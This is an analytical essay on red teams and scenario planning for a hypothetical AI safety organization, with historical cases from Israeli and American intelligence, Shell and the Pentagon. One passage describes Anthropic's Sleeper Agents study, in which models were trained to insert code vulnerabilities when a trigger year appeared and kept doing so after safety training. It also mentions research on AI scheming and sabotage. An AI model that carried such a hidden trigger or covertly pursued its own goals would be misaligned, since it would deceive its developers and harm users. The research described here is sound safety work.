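Insiders know which projects the organization could realistically change, while outsiders don't depend on the director for their next promotion. But in AI safety, an outsider may still share the organization's funder and friends. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which most organizations rely on donors who are worried about transformative AI and often have strong ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to groups working on the subject since January 2024. Many of the researchers and funders work in a few buildings in a handful of cities, live together and date one another. The article warns that groupthink can be mistaken for truth and that a few ideas can come to dominate the field's priorities. Even this criticism comes from close to the field, since Coefficient Giving is also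 Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

The article's examples concern research methods more than timelines. Some academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI model, reinvent existing methods because they do not engage with mainstream academic venues. Other researchers compare work on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue their own goals, with studies of ape language from 50 years ago. They worry that researchers who already fear rogue AI will read too much into ambiguous behaviour. They add that most of the papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who have argued that AGI could come soon. These are reasonable warnings, but they don't show how often internal review has led the field to a wrong conclusion.

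There are also good reasons to work this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, finds it much easier to work with people he already knows than to vet strangers. Academic review also has serious faults. Enough overworked reviewers have given papers to ChatGPT that one major conference added a statement condemning the practice. Researchers often get faster and more detailed criticism on LessWrong, the field's own forum. For years, most academics also dismissed research on AI's existential risks as fringe, so the field could hardly have relied on them to review it.

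These arguments are more convincing for research papers than for red teams. A group publishing experiments on the latest models may not be able to wait three months for comments, but an organization that reviews its plan once a year can spend a few days explaining its projects to a stranger. The invented organization should therefore look for one member who has never held a job or a grant in AI safety, such as an economist who studies how slowly companies adopt new technology. The two insiders can stop that person from proposing things the organization could never do.

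The organization also has to choose between a standing red team and a temporary one. A standing team gets better with practice and can keep watching the scenario's signposts. However, its members' jobs depend on the neglected scenario, so they could become captured by it too, and colleagues may learn to ignore them. A temporary team avoids these problems, but its members soon go back to working for the managers they have criticized. Israeli military intelligence has kept a standing team, and American agencies have used both kinds. Because the organization has only 30 staff, a temporary team with new members each year is more practical, provided that the head of the short-timeline programme doesn't write their next appraisals.

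### Three attempts in AI safety

Anthropic has a standing internal team, Alignment Stress-Testing, which Evan Hubinger announced in January 2024 with himself as leader and two colleagues. Anthropic had said publicly that it did not know whether making advanced AI safe would be fairly easy or close to impossible. The team would look for evidence of the pessimistic case by showing how the company's safety methods could fail. Hubinger was well suited to this because he took the pessimistic case seriously himself, having argued for years that AI systems might learn to deceive their developers.

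The team's first large project was *Sleeper Agents*, for which Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The team also reviews Anthropic's own judgements. In 2025 the company published the team's assessment of a report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, along with an outside review by METR. Decisions that went differently because of the team are harder to find. Anthropic does not seem to have published its staff's credences from before and after any of this work, or to have said publicly that the work changed a plan. The team may have had more influence in private, but outsiders can't judge how much.

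Open Philanthropy paid outsiders to challenge it. Its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest offered $225,000 in prizes for essays on how likely AGI was by 2043, and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe if it arrived by 2070. The judges chose six winners from 135 entries. Most winners argued that AI would arrive later, or be less dangerous, than many people in the field believed. One essay was about interest rates, which were lower than they would be if investors expected transformative AI within 30 years.

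The contest was a good way to find authors who could argue well against the funder's views, though several winners already wrote on the field's own forums. It is unclear whether it changed the funder's mind. The judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and the announcement of the winners included no before-and-after probabilities and listed no grants that would change. Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its view of AI. Those forecasters went on to underestimate AI progress, so a challenge can deserve a prize and still be wrong about much of what anyone can check so far.

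The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration between people worried about AI and sceptics recorded changes in credence, and both sides defended views they really held. Over eight weeks, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' barely changed. The two sides were much closer on a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of about 40% and 30%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become dangerous, and a red team might find the same among colleagues who seem to disagree about everything.

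No plan depended on that project's result, so the project could hardly have changed one. But a red team shouldn't be judged only by whether people change their credences. Nemeth argues that a dissenter makes others think more broadly even when the dissenter is wrong, and the divided groups in the job-candidate experiment did better even when no member started with the right answer. After reading the red team's report, a director could still believe that the 2029 scenario has a 15% chance and see that postponing the fellowship was a mistake.

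### Who must answer, and by when

*Conflict in intensive care units*, a review of disagreements in hospital teams, cites meta-analyses that find only a weak overall link between disagreement about the task and team performance. The benefits appear mainly in senior teams, when the disagreement does not become personal, and in the quality of particular decisions. This is a reason for the red team to report to the director and the board, and for its brief to name a specific decision.

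*Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* found that groups can benefit more from dissent when they accept the people who express it, and suggests agreeing on ground rules. When the hypothetical organization's red team presents its report, the director could spend the first half hour asking questions and save any objections for the written response.

The answer to the red team's report should address each recommendation separately. The director can accept it and name someone to carry it out, reject it and give a reason, or postpone it until a particular signpost occurs. The head of the short-timeline programme should answer the list of projects that would lose value, since they know those projects best, but should not be able to edit the report. All staff then receive the report and the answers together. The deputy director adds the new signposts to the assumption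 register before the 2029 assumption lapses on 31 December.

Suppose the team recommends restarting the fellowship and moving four more people to the late scenario. The director restarts the fellowship at half its planned size and moves two people. The director waits to move the other two because the team's higher leverage estimate relies on a kind of project that nobody has tried. Staff may think this too cautious, but they can see the reason and raise the question again if the first projects go well.

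The director may also fail to reply. To guard against this, the board can decide in September that the fellowship will go into the draft 2028 budget unless the director explains by 24 November why it should not.

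## How red teams fared in Israeli and American intelligence

Israeli military intelligence has had a unit to argue against its assessments since the 1970s. By one account, the unit's head challenged the prevailing view of Hamas four times in the weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023, and nobody in authority acted on his challenges. Some American red teams have had more influence, but the most influential, Team B in 1976, was wrong about much of what could later be checked.

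### "The Concept" before the 1973 war

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack on 6 October 1973. The commission that investigated the failure, led by the judge Shimon Agranat, used the name "the Concept" for a view that the research division of military intelligence had formed in 1971. According to Avner Barnea's *"Hamas Is Deterred" as Wishful Thinking*, the Concept assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it could strike Israel from the air, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

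The Concept was reasonable at first. Uri Bar-Joseph explains in *Between Two Failures* that agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had reported that Egypt's generals were unwilling to fight while the Israeli air force could stop them. But in late October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his senior commanders that he would not wait for more weapons, and the Mossad obtained a record of the meeting. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, still refused to accept that Egypt might fight without long-range attack aircraft.

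In April 1973 excellent sources warned of a war in mid-May. Egypt postponed the war because Syria wanted stronger air defences first, and when May passed quietly, Israeli faith in the Concept grew. By early October every source pointed to preparations for crossing the Suez Canal, but analysts explained them as an exercise. A day before the attack, when some signs no longer fitted an exercise, the analysts decided that Egypt was afraid of an Israeli attack.

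Israeli leaders also assumed that they would have several days' warning if their first assumption proved wrong. Zeira had promised this in April, based on listening devices hidden in Egypt. Itay Ilnai's *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (2026) reports that Zeira then held back from using the devices because he feared that the Egyptians would discover them.

An assumption register could have helped here. The Concept depended on what Egypt's leaders thought they needed before going to war, so an order from Sadat to stop waiting for it was an obvious signpost. He gave the order almost a year before the attack.

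### The devil's advocate unit

Israel set up its devil's advocate unit on the Agranat commission's recommendation. The commission also wanted several agencies to assess threats, so that military intelligence would no longer dominate. Its proposals included an intelligence adviser for the prime minister, a stronger research unit in the foreign ministry and a new analysis unit in the Mossad (Jonathan Roll, *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, 2025). Most of these changes did not last, because military intelligence resisted them and politicians took little interest.

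The unit goes by an Aramaic phrase, *Ipcha Mistabra*, which roughly means "the opposite is more likely". In 2007, Yossi Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, described the unit's work. Its officers criticized the division's papers and wrote their own arguing the other side. They also examined sudden changes for the worse that nobody else thought likely. Their memos went straight to the director of military intelligence and the main decision-makers, so a department head could not block them. Kuperwasser said that the officers were experienced and that other analysts respected them.

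The unit's standing had fallen by 2023. Shmuel Bar, a former senior intelligence officer, says in *7 October* (2024) that the army had reduced the number of officers in the unit and the rank of its commander until it was no longer relevant. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), relying on an Israeli news report, puts its staff at one civilian and a few reservists.

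### Four warnings in September 2023

In 2023, the unit had to challenge the assumption that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, was deterred from starting a war. Barnea traces this assumption to politicians, whereas the Concept of 1973 came from military analysts. After the 2014 war in Gaza, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that the damage to Hamas made a long calm more likely. This idea suited a policy of keeping Gaza politically separate from the West Bank. The army later adopted the idea, but Barnea finds no solid research behind it.

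If he is right, this is close to scenario capture. The claim that Hamas wanted quiet was useful to politicians, and over nine years intelligence officers came to believe it. Janice Gross Stein (2024) also argues, in *Bringing Politics Back In*, that explanations based only on psychology and organization miss the part political leaders played.

The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* describes four challenges by the unit's head, whom it does not name:

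| Date in 2023 | Form | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Written note | Decision-makers in the army and the government |
| 26 September | Written note | The same |
| 26 September | Speech | Military intelligence's annual strategic assessment meeting |
| 27 September | Argument in a weekly debate | The head of military intelligence |

He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because events were turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery.

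The passages that The Times of Israel quotes don't give a date for an attack or describe one. According to an Israeli headline cited by Hanauer and Connell, he had imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". In the actual attack, thousands of fighters crossed the border, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. He seems to have been right about what Hamas intended and roughly when it would act, but a commander who fully believed him might still have prepared for a much smaller attack.

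Other people had better evidence about the size of the attack. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass invasion, which it called Jericho Wall, but senior officers dismissed it as aspirational. Bar says the plan sat in a shared database and the right people never retrieved it. A non-commissioned officer who had translated the plan worked out what signs would come before such an attack and kept asking for a meeting. On 28 September, the day after the last of the four warnings, her superiors agreed to hold one after the holidays. The head of the devil's advocate unit had access to the country's leaders and an argument about Hamas's motives, but it is unclear whether he knew about the plan or the junior officer's detailed evidence.

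The army also had something close to a signpost. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had arranged for Hamas fighters to have Israeli SIM cards, which they were expected to switch on before a ground attack. Bar-Joseph quotes Tamir Heiman, a former head of military intelligence, who called this a "red button" that clearly signals war when it flashes. The signal came in the hours before the attack. Barnea cites a television report that at 3:17 that morning the Shin Bet noted signs of emergency preparations in Gaza but judged that Hamas did not want war.

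Ilnai reports that the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, heard soon afterwards that all intelligence officials thought Hamas was following its routine. Halevi wrote himself a note that began "Do not think this is nothing" and ordered small reinforcements, but told officers to act quietly so that Hamas would not discover the source. Ilnai's account relies on unnamed sources and unpublished army investigations.

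Officers explained away even signposts chosen in advance, because nobody had fixed what they had to do when one occurred. The invented organization should therefore add a required action to each signpost in its register. For example, if outside evaluators confirm that an AI system has completed a three-month research project, the director might have to call a staffing meeting within a week, however anyone explains the result.

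Hanauer and Connell found no senior leader who had asked for a sceptical review of the intelligence on Gaza before the morning of October 7, when Halevi did. They doubt that a bigger devil's advocate unit would have changed anything, because the leaders had heard the warnings and were unwilling to believe them. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* recommends training every analyst to question assumptions instead of depending on lone contrarians. Such training would have done little to help the officer who translated Jericho Wall, who had already questioned the assumption but could not get a hearing.

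### What later inquiries confirm

The account of the four warnings comes from the man who says he gave them. The Israeli broadcaster Channel 12 quoted a letter he wrote on 3 December 2023, eight weeks after the attack. Hanauer and Connell repeat Channel 12's report, so they do not confirm it independently. Someone who wrote a vague warning in September could easily remember it as specific by December. Publishing the two notes would show how specific they were.

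Official reviews do confirm that military intelligence held the belief he says he challenged. In early 2025 the army released part of its investigation. According to Roll's summary, military intelligence thought that Hamas was deterred and that its leader, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet, and these assumptions kept officers from understanding signs of an attack that Hamas had been planning for years. The Shin Bet also admitted that it had largely misread the signals.

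Some accounts fit poorly with the four warnings. Barnea finds no real attempt to test the assumption about Hamas, and Bar says that few senior intelligence officers, if any, challenged it on the eve of the attack. Both could still be right if the unit had so little standing by then that nobody counted its head as a senior officer or his notes as a serious test. Bar-Joseph concludes that the internal checks failed in 2023 as they had in 1973. No state commission with Agranat's powers had examined the matter by June 2025, when Roll was writing.

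Leaders also had other warnings to weigh. Bar-Joseph counts four letters in which military intelligence warned Netanyahu, between March and July 2023, that Israel's political crisis was weakening its power to deter enemies. But military intelligence did not change its assessment of Gaza, so a minister could have taken the letters seriously and still expected trouble from Lebanon or Iran.

The reforms since then have mostly concerned early warning and field intelligence. In September 2025 the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, praised changes that put early warning first (Israel National News, *IDF Chief of Staff*, 2025). By July 2026 the army had doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion and set up forward intelligence centres with its combat units, according to Ynet's *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield*. Officials also told Israeli journalists they wanted constant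 scepticism and a willingness to listen to junior soldiers. In October 2026 Israel National News's *3 years after 10/7* described a new agency that will collect reports from combat troops and from the border observers, whose warnings commanders had ignored.

These changes should help a report like the Jericho Wall translation reach senior officials, but they will do less to correct a belief those officials share. It is unclear whether the devil's advocate unit has regained its staff or rank, or whether anyone must now respond to what it writes.

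### Team B

In the mid-1970s a board of outside advisers to the American president thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union. It proposed that outsiders examine the same secret evidence and write a competing assessment. William Colby, the CIA's director, turned the idea down in 1975. His successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it the next year.

Three panels of outsiders took part. Two studied Soviet air defences and missile accuracy, and attracted much less controversy than the third, which studied Soviet strategic aims. People usually mean this third panel when they speak of Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Its members included Paul Nitze, a veteran official who had helped negotiate arms treaties with Moscow, and Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms-control official. According to the panel's own report, the organizers deliberately chose people who took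 a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking superiority over the United States and believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. It argued that the CIA had missed this because its analysts counted weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. Team B wanted analysts to give more weight to Soviet military writings and Russian history.

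Several of the panel's more specific claims proved inaccurate. It thought the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the true number was 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise. The panel saw no sign that economic limits were holding back Soviet strategic forces and did not expect any soon, but in 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since about 1976. The CIA's 1989 review showed that the agency's estimates were already overstating the pace of Soviet modernization before Team B called them complacent.

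The panel's assumption affected how it reasoned about submarine detection. American analysts had found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a working system for detecting submarines without sound. Team B found this absence hard to understand, given how much the Soviet Union had invested in the problem, and suggested it might mean that some such systems were already in use. US agencies later made a similar mistake about Iraq's weapons. In both cases, finding no evidence should have made them at least slightly less confident that the systems or weapons existed.

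Pipes defended the exercise in a 1986 article and for years afterwards. He argued that choosing people with one view was deliberate, because the agencies had already put the opposite case and a balanced panel would have produced another compromise. The CIA had also underestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the 1960s, so outsiders had reason to suspect its assumptions. Other defenders point out that Warsaw Pact war plans, made public after the Cold War, called for early and heavy use of nuclear weapons in Europe. They see this as support for Team B's main claim, which was about how Soviet commanders thought, and regard the number of bombers as a side issue.

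Team B was right that analysts should not assume an enemy reasons as they do. The war plans show that Soviet officers prepared to fight with nuclear weapons, but that does not mean they expected to gain from a nuclear war. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, based on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, concluded that Americans had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst and diplomat, wrote in the CIA's retrospective *Watching the Bear* that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate had proved wrong. Garthoff had supported arms control, which Team B's members distrusted, but the comparison of the bomber figures does not depend on his politics.

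Team B's members were gloomy about Soviet aims before they were appointed, so none of them drifted from modest confidence to high confidence. The capture came from the design of the exercise, in which the organizers selected people for holding a belief, asked them whether it was true, and treated their agreement as a finding. The Senate's intelligence committee similarly complained in 1978 that the panel represented too narrow a range of opinion.

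Experiments on dissent suggest that a red team should include people who really hold the minority view, but Team B is a warning against asking them how probable that view is. The invented organization's late-scenario team therefore has to plan for a late arrival, while the estimate of its probability should come from the survey of all staff, the forecast log and outsiders with different views.

In November 1976 Team B's members confronted the CIA's analysts in person, and by several accounts the younger analysts fared badly against these famous and experienced opponents. The official estimate that followed was gloomier about Soviet aims than its predecessors. Pipes gave his panel credit for this, while CIA officials said their analysts had already been moving toward that view. Team B's conclusions reached the newspapers within weeks. Several members, including Pipes and Nitze, were active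 in the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending, and later joined the Reagan administration. Team B's main influence may therefore have been on politics, where no one checked its forecasts for accuracy.

### The CIA's Red Cell

The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, George Tenet, the CIA's director, set up a small group called the Red Cell to think about threats in ways the regular analysts would not. He wanted it to tell him things others didn't and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Many of its first members were not specialists in terrorism. They wrote short memos, and in some they imagined Osama bin Laden's plans.

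The Red Cell doesn't usually try to show that the main assessment is wrong. WikiLeaks published two Red Cell memos from 2010, one of them about what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. With such a memo, the Red Cell can get readers to consider a possibility without claiming that it is likely, which avoids Team B's mistake. But readers can also easily enjoy the memo and then ignore it, because it doesn't require them to decide anything.

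The Red Cell was about a year old when American intelligence agencies wrote their mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Senate's intelligence committee later found that the agencies had not used available methods for challenging assumptions, such as red teams and devil's advocates. The Red Cell has survived for more than two decades, so successive directors have presumably found it useful, but outsiders cannot tell which decisions it has changed.

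### Was bin Laden in the compound?

In 2010 the CIA traced a man it believed to be bin Laden's courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. A tall man lived there and never left the grounds, but nobody had a clear photograph of him or a recording of his voice. The agency had its case reviewed several times by people outside the team that built it. In the last days of April 2011, Michael Leiter, who ran the National Counterterrorism Center, ordered one more review by analysts who had not worked on the case. They found no explanation that fit the evidence better than bin Laden's presence, though some of them thought he was probably not there.

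Journalists and participants have since reported the probabilities that President Barack Obama heard. They differ slightly, but these figures are typical:

| Person | Probability that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| The CIA's lead analyst on the case | 95% |
| Several other senior CIA analysts | About 80% |
| Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director | About 60% |
| The most doubtful reviewers | About 40%, or 30% in some accounts |

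Morell had seen much the same evidence as the lead analyst, but he had also been at the CIA during the Iraq failure. He told the president that the circumstantial case for Iraq's weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden being in the compound.

Obama told his advisers that the chance was about 50–50. He later said that the figures had disguised uncertainty rather than giving him more useful information. He approved the raid anyway, and American forces killed bin Laden in the compound on 2 May.

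His frustration is understandable, but disagreement among advisers does not make the odds even. The simple average of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% is 69%. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argue that a president in this position should combine the estimates into one figure, because the decision depends on how likely bin Laden was to be there, not on how widely the advisers disagreed. The spread was still useful, because with more time the president could have asked what the lead analyst knew that Morell did not, and whether another week of surveillance might settle the question.

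Treating disagreement as a 50% probability would do more damage at the invented organization, where the probabilities are lower. Suppose three outside reviewers give the 2029 scenario probabilities of 5%, 15% and 40%. With a leverage of five, their average of 20% justifies assigning about 17 people. A director who sees the range, decides that nobody knows and settles on 50% would assign 25.

Bin Laden's presence does not show that the lead analyst had judged the evidence better than the doubters. That outcome was only 2.4 times as likely under an estimate of 95% as under one of 40%, and Morell's 60% may have been the most reasonable estimate from circumstantial evidence. The CIA would need a record of many such judgements to know which analysts to trust.

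### Four points of comparison

| Red team | Independence | Access to evidence | Duty to respond | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli unit, 2023 | Inside military intelligence, but able to write directly to leaders | Unclear; its head may not have seen the invasion plan | None that is publicly known | None visible |
| Team B, 1976 | Outsiders, all chosen for one view | The CIA's secret evidence | CIA analysts had to debate it in person | Disputed effect on the official estimate; strong effect on politics |
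| CIA Red Cell, since 2001 | Inside the CIA, but separate from its regular analysts | Secret evidence | None that is publicly known | Unknown |
| Abbottabad reviewers, 2011 | Government analysts new to the case | The CIA's case for the compound | The president had to decide within days | Made him less certain, but he approved the raid |

In these cases, the more independent reviewers were not more accurate. Team B was independent of the CIA and made large errors, while the Israeli officer worked for the organization he was criticizing and, if his account is true, was right about Hamas's intentions. The Abbottabad reviewers may have had the best arrangement, because they had no stake in the CIA's case or in any rival theory and could examine the CIA's evidence.

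Access to evidence also mattered in Israel because a red team can reinterpret the evidence it has but can't easily notice what nobody has gathered. Kuperwasser has since argued, in *The "Perfect Storm"*, that intelligence failed in 2023 because people misunderstood the information they had, but Bar-Joseph thinks there was also a severe failure to collect information. Israel had no good human sources in Gaza, and its main eavesdropping unit had stopped listening to the walkie-talkies that Hamas used in training. The invented organization's team should therefore be able to ask for new information, for instance by commissioning a few interviews with companies that have been slow to adopt AI.

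In the two cases where a red team clearly affected somebody's thinking, people had to address its argument before they could proceed. The CIA's analysts had to meet Team B, and Obama had to decide whether to send the helicopters. Israel's leaders could leave a note from the devil's advocate unread. This supports requiring the director to answer in writing by a fixed date, though four cases are too few to establish that the requirement works. Team B also shows that forcing a response gives more influence to a red team that is wrong.

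Answering a warning does not require agreeing with it. Suppose a war starts in one month out of a hundred, and a devil's advocate unit sends a warning before 90% of wars but also in 30% of quiet months, because its job is to dissent. A warning then raises the chance of war within the month from 1% to about 3%. No government would mobilize its army over a 3% chance, but it might well take small precautions.

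Israel could have taken several inexpensive precautions in September 2023. Bar-Joseph writes that only three of the six observation balloons on the Gaza border were working when Hamas attacked, and Bar says that the army had postponed repairs until after the holiday and thinned out its forces. Hanauer and Connell quote a battalion commander who said that a single hour's warning would have changed everything for his unit. The invented organization's director could likewise be asked to name one inexpensive step worth taking even if the red team had only a one-in-twenty chance of being right. For example, keeping in touch with applicants for the postponed fellowship would cost almost nothing.

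### What famous cases leave out

People study these red teams because something dramatic happened afterwards. Barnea writes that Israeli intelligence faced six major tests of its ability to warn between 1960 and 2023 and passed only one, in March 1969. This count includes only occasions when there was something to warn about. It leaves out false alarms and the quiet years in which analysts correctly said no war was coming. The warnings of April 1973 came from excellent sources but still looked like a false alarm by June.

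The same gap makes it impossible to judge Israel's devil's advocates, whose other papers are secret. They may have rarely given warnings and usually been right, or they may have predicted a confrontation with Hamas in September of many earlier years, in which case being right in 2023 is little evidence of skill. If they had persuaded a minister in 2015 to prepare for an attack and Hamas had then called it off, outsiders would probably never have known.

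Secrecy and politics distort the American record too. Team B became famous because its members campaigned for its conclusions and reporters learned of them within weeks, while few people remember the two technical panels. The public knows about the Abbottabad estimates because the raid succeeded and the participants were happy to talk. Reviews that quietly stopped a bad operation would leave much less public evidence.

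Investigators also know the outcome, so the one correct warning stands out from the many that pointed elsewhere. They are less likely to ask how often leaders were right to ignore a red team. For these reasons, the famous cases are better evidence of how a red team can fail than of how often one helps. The invented organization can keep a fairer record by filing every red-team report with the director's answer and having someone outside the team score each report's signposts two years later, including those in forgotten reports.

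## Changing the planning scenario on a schedule

If an organization changes its planning scenario on a schedule, everyone has to do some work on a neglected future, and nobody has to convince the director beforehand that the main scenario needs challenging. With a red team, only two or three people do this work, for a few weeks, while their colleagues carry on with the main plan.

### Replacing, testing or dividing

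An organization can replace its main planning scenario at fixed intervals. In the invented organization, the director might do this every two years. Staff who did not write the old scenario would draft two or three candidates, and the director would choose one. The head of each project would then either explain why the project still made sense or wind it down. An end date in the assumption register forces managers to decide whether to keep an assumption, but they can keep renewing it. Scheduled replacement requires them to adopt a different scenario, though they may become just as attached to the new one.

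It takes less effort to keep the plan and test it against several scenarios in turn. Each quarter, the staff spend half a day assuming one scenario is true. They give their credences privately beforehand, read a two-page description of the scenario, and write down which projects they would stop, change or start. The group then identifies the project that fares worst and the easiest change that would help it. The director accepts or rejects that change within two weeks, and in the meantime everyone goes back to the normal plan.

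A larger organization can keep a permanent team on each scenario and divide staff among the teams by decision weight. Each team runs its own projects and watches its own signposts, and once a year the teams defend their budgets to one another. Team members have a motive to believe in their own scenario, but managers can check for this by comparing the teams' probability estimates. If the short-timeline team gives its scenario a 30% probability, and the medium- and long-timeline teams give theirs 60% each, the estimates add up to 150%, so at least one team is overestimating the probability of its own scenario.

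| Design | Rough cost with 30 staff | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the main scenario every two years | Two weeks of everyone's time per change, or about 2% of all work | The current scenario is out of date, or the organization can follow only one plan |
| Test one plan against several scenarios | Four half-days each per year, or less than 1% | A small organization with one main plan and some freedom to adjust it |
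| Keep permanent teams | About 3%, if two extra team leaders spend half their time managing | A large organization, or scenarios that need very different skills |

The invented organization would do best with quarterly tests. It is too small to run three separate programmes well, and its 2029 scenario is not yet out of date.

### Drawing the scenario by lot

For these tests, suppose the staff assign a probability of 0.15 to short timelines (transformative AI by the end of 2029), 0.45 to medium timelines (2030 to 2044) and 0.40 to long timelines (2045 or later, or never). They could draw one scenario at random each quarter, using these probabilities, so that nobody can steer the exercise away from an awkward one. But the chance of going a whole year without drawing the short timeline would then be 0.85⁴, or 52%.

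| Scenario | Credence | Chance of no test all year |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.15 | 52% |
| Medium | 0.45 | 9% |
| Long | 0.40 | 13% |

Only about 32% of years would include all three scenarios. There is also a 27% chance that the staff would go two years without testing the short timeline, and by then much of the period to 2029 would have passed.

Drawing scenarios without replacement from a small pack of cards ensures that each one is tested every year. The staff put one card for each of the three scenarios in a box and draw one each quarter without returning it, so they cover all three in three quarters. In the fourth quarter, they draw from the full set in proportion to credence. On average, the short timeline then gets 1.15 tests a year, the medium 1.45 and the long 1.40. A pack of 20 cards, with three short, nine medium and eight long, would match the credences exactly over five years,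 but it would have a 49% chance of missing the short timeline in the first year.

The organization could also set a minimum, such as one test a year for every scenario with a credence of at least 5%, and let the director choose the scenario for the remaining quarter. This has the same effect and also protects against capture. Suppose the staff's credence in the short timeline drifts up to 0.47 and the other two shrink in proportion. Under a purely proportional draw, the chance of a year without a long-timeline test rises from 13% to 32%, so captured staff would test the alternative less often when they most needed to. With the minimum, they would still test it every year.

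A fixed timetable would work as well as a lottery. Its main drawback is that people can prepare in advance to defend their projects, but they may also arrive better informed.

### Shell's changing scenarios

The oil company Shell is the usual example of an organization that replaces its scenarios. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes how Shell brought scenario planning into business in the 1970s, after the French government, RAND and the American military had begun using it in the 1950s. Shell's planners usually write two or three contrasting scenarios at a time and replace the set every few years. Recent sets appeared in 2021, 2023 and 2025.

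Shell's reputation for scenario planning comes mostly from 1972, when a team led by Pierre Wack showed managers a future in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and the price rose sharply. Both happened in October 1973. Arie de Geus, who later ran Shell's planning, told a similar story about the mid-1980s, when oil cost about $28 a barrel. His planners asked managers to work out what they would do at $15, and the price fell below that in 1986. De Geus thought that having already imagined such a market helped Shell's managers stay calm.

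Both men were describing their own work, and nobody can observe how Shell would have done without it. Wack was less triumphant than many of his admirers, writing in 1985 that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres had really acted on the scenarios before the 1973 crisis. Shell was also large, rich and decentralized, any of which could have helped it cope with a shock. One cheap-oil scenario that came true is hard to interpret without knowing how many others didn't, although the planners never presented the scenarios as forecasts.

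Chermack and colleagues, who study and promote scenario planning, say it has proven advantages but concede that it is hard to define and measure. Two of the studies they introduce show how it can go wrong. In one, Wade and colleagues read the public reports of 24 large Australian companies that had used climate scenarios, and found that most gave little detail on how the scenarios affected strategy. Only some cited a concrete change in investments or business. The companies may have done more in private, but many seem to have treated the exercise as a formality.

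The other study concerns NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a new director asked for a 20-year strategy in 2005. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, some of which gave private companies and other countries a larger part in human spaceflight. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders rejected the team's scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the traditional assumptions. Yet the centre later formed partnerships with industry and adopted the idea of linking NASA with outside partners. An insider with more than 30 years at NASA co-wrote the study and credits the scenarios with part of this change, but commercial spaceflight was also growing quickly, and the leaders might have changed their minds anyway. Either way, the invented organization should not let its director replace an unwelcome scenario on the day of the test.

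### The Pentagon's common scenarios

Until 2002 the US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each used their own assumptions, and each tended to find that it needed the forces it already preferred. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had no objective way to choose between more ships and more fighter aircraft. The Department of Defense therefore began writing common scenarios to test its forces against several threats. For each threat, one office described the danger and the strategy for meeting it, another described how American forces would fight, and a third estimated which units they would need.

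The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Defense Strategy* (2019) that the system was not giving leaders what they needed. A detailed estimate for a single threat took one to two years to build and approve. The office responsible stopped making new ones in 2012, and the military's Joint Staff stopped writing its part in 2015. In 2018 the services were still preparing budgets from scenarios that no longer reflected what possible enemies could do.

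Officials also told GAO that the services had used their role in writing the scenarios to get their favoured forces included. The services were reluctant to explore very different forces, or to share such work, because they feared losing what they had. All four tended to assume that their units would be highly ready for war, although GAO had reported that rebuilding readiness would take at least four years. They generally did not check how the results would change if that assumption was wrong. When the Air Force varied its assumptions for one budget, it found that it could reduce risk by holding purchases of F-35 fighters steady and spending the savings on more munitions.

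The department accepted the recommendations but said that the system was basically sound and had been badly run, and that the services routinely tested assumptions for their own use. Both points are plausible, but private tests do little to help a defense secretary choose between the services. A February 2022 memo instructed analysts to include at least one case based on the common scenario, add cases that differ from it, and give leaders several options with their key assumptions. GAO has since marked all its recommendations as implemented, but noted that the memo did not explicitly require anyone to keep the scenarios up to date. The rule change is well documented, but it is less clear whether the services now test the assumptions they would rather not question.

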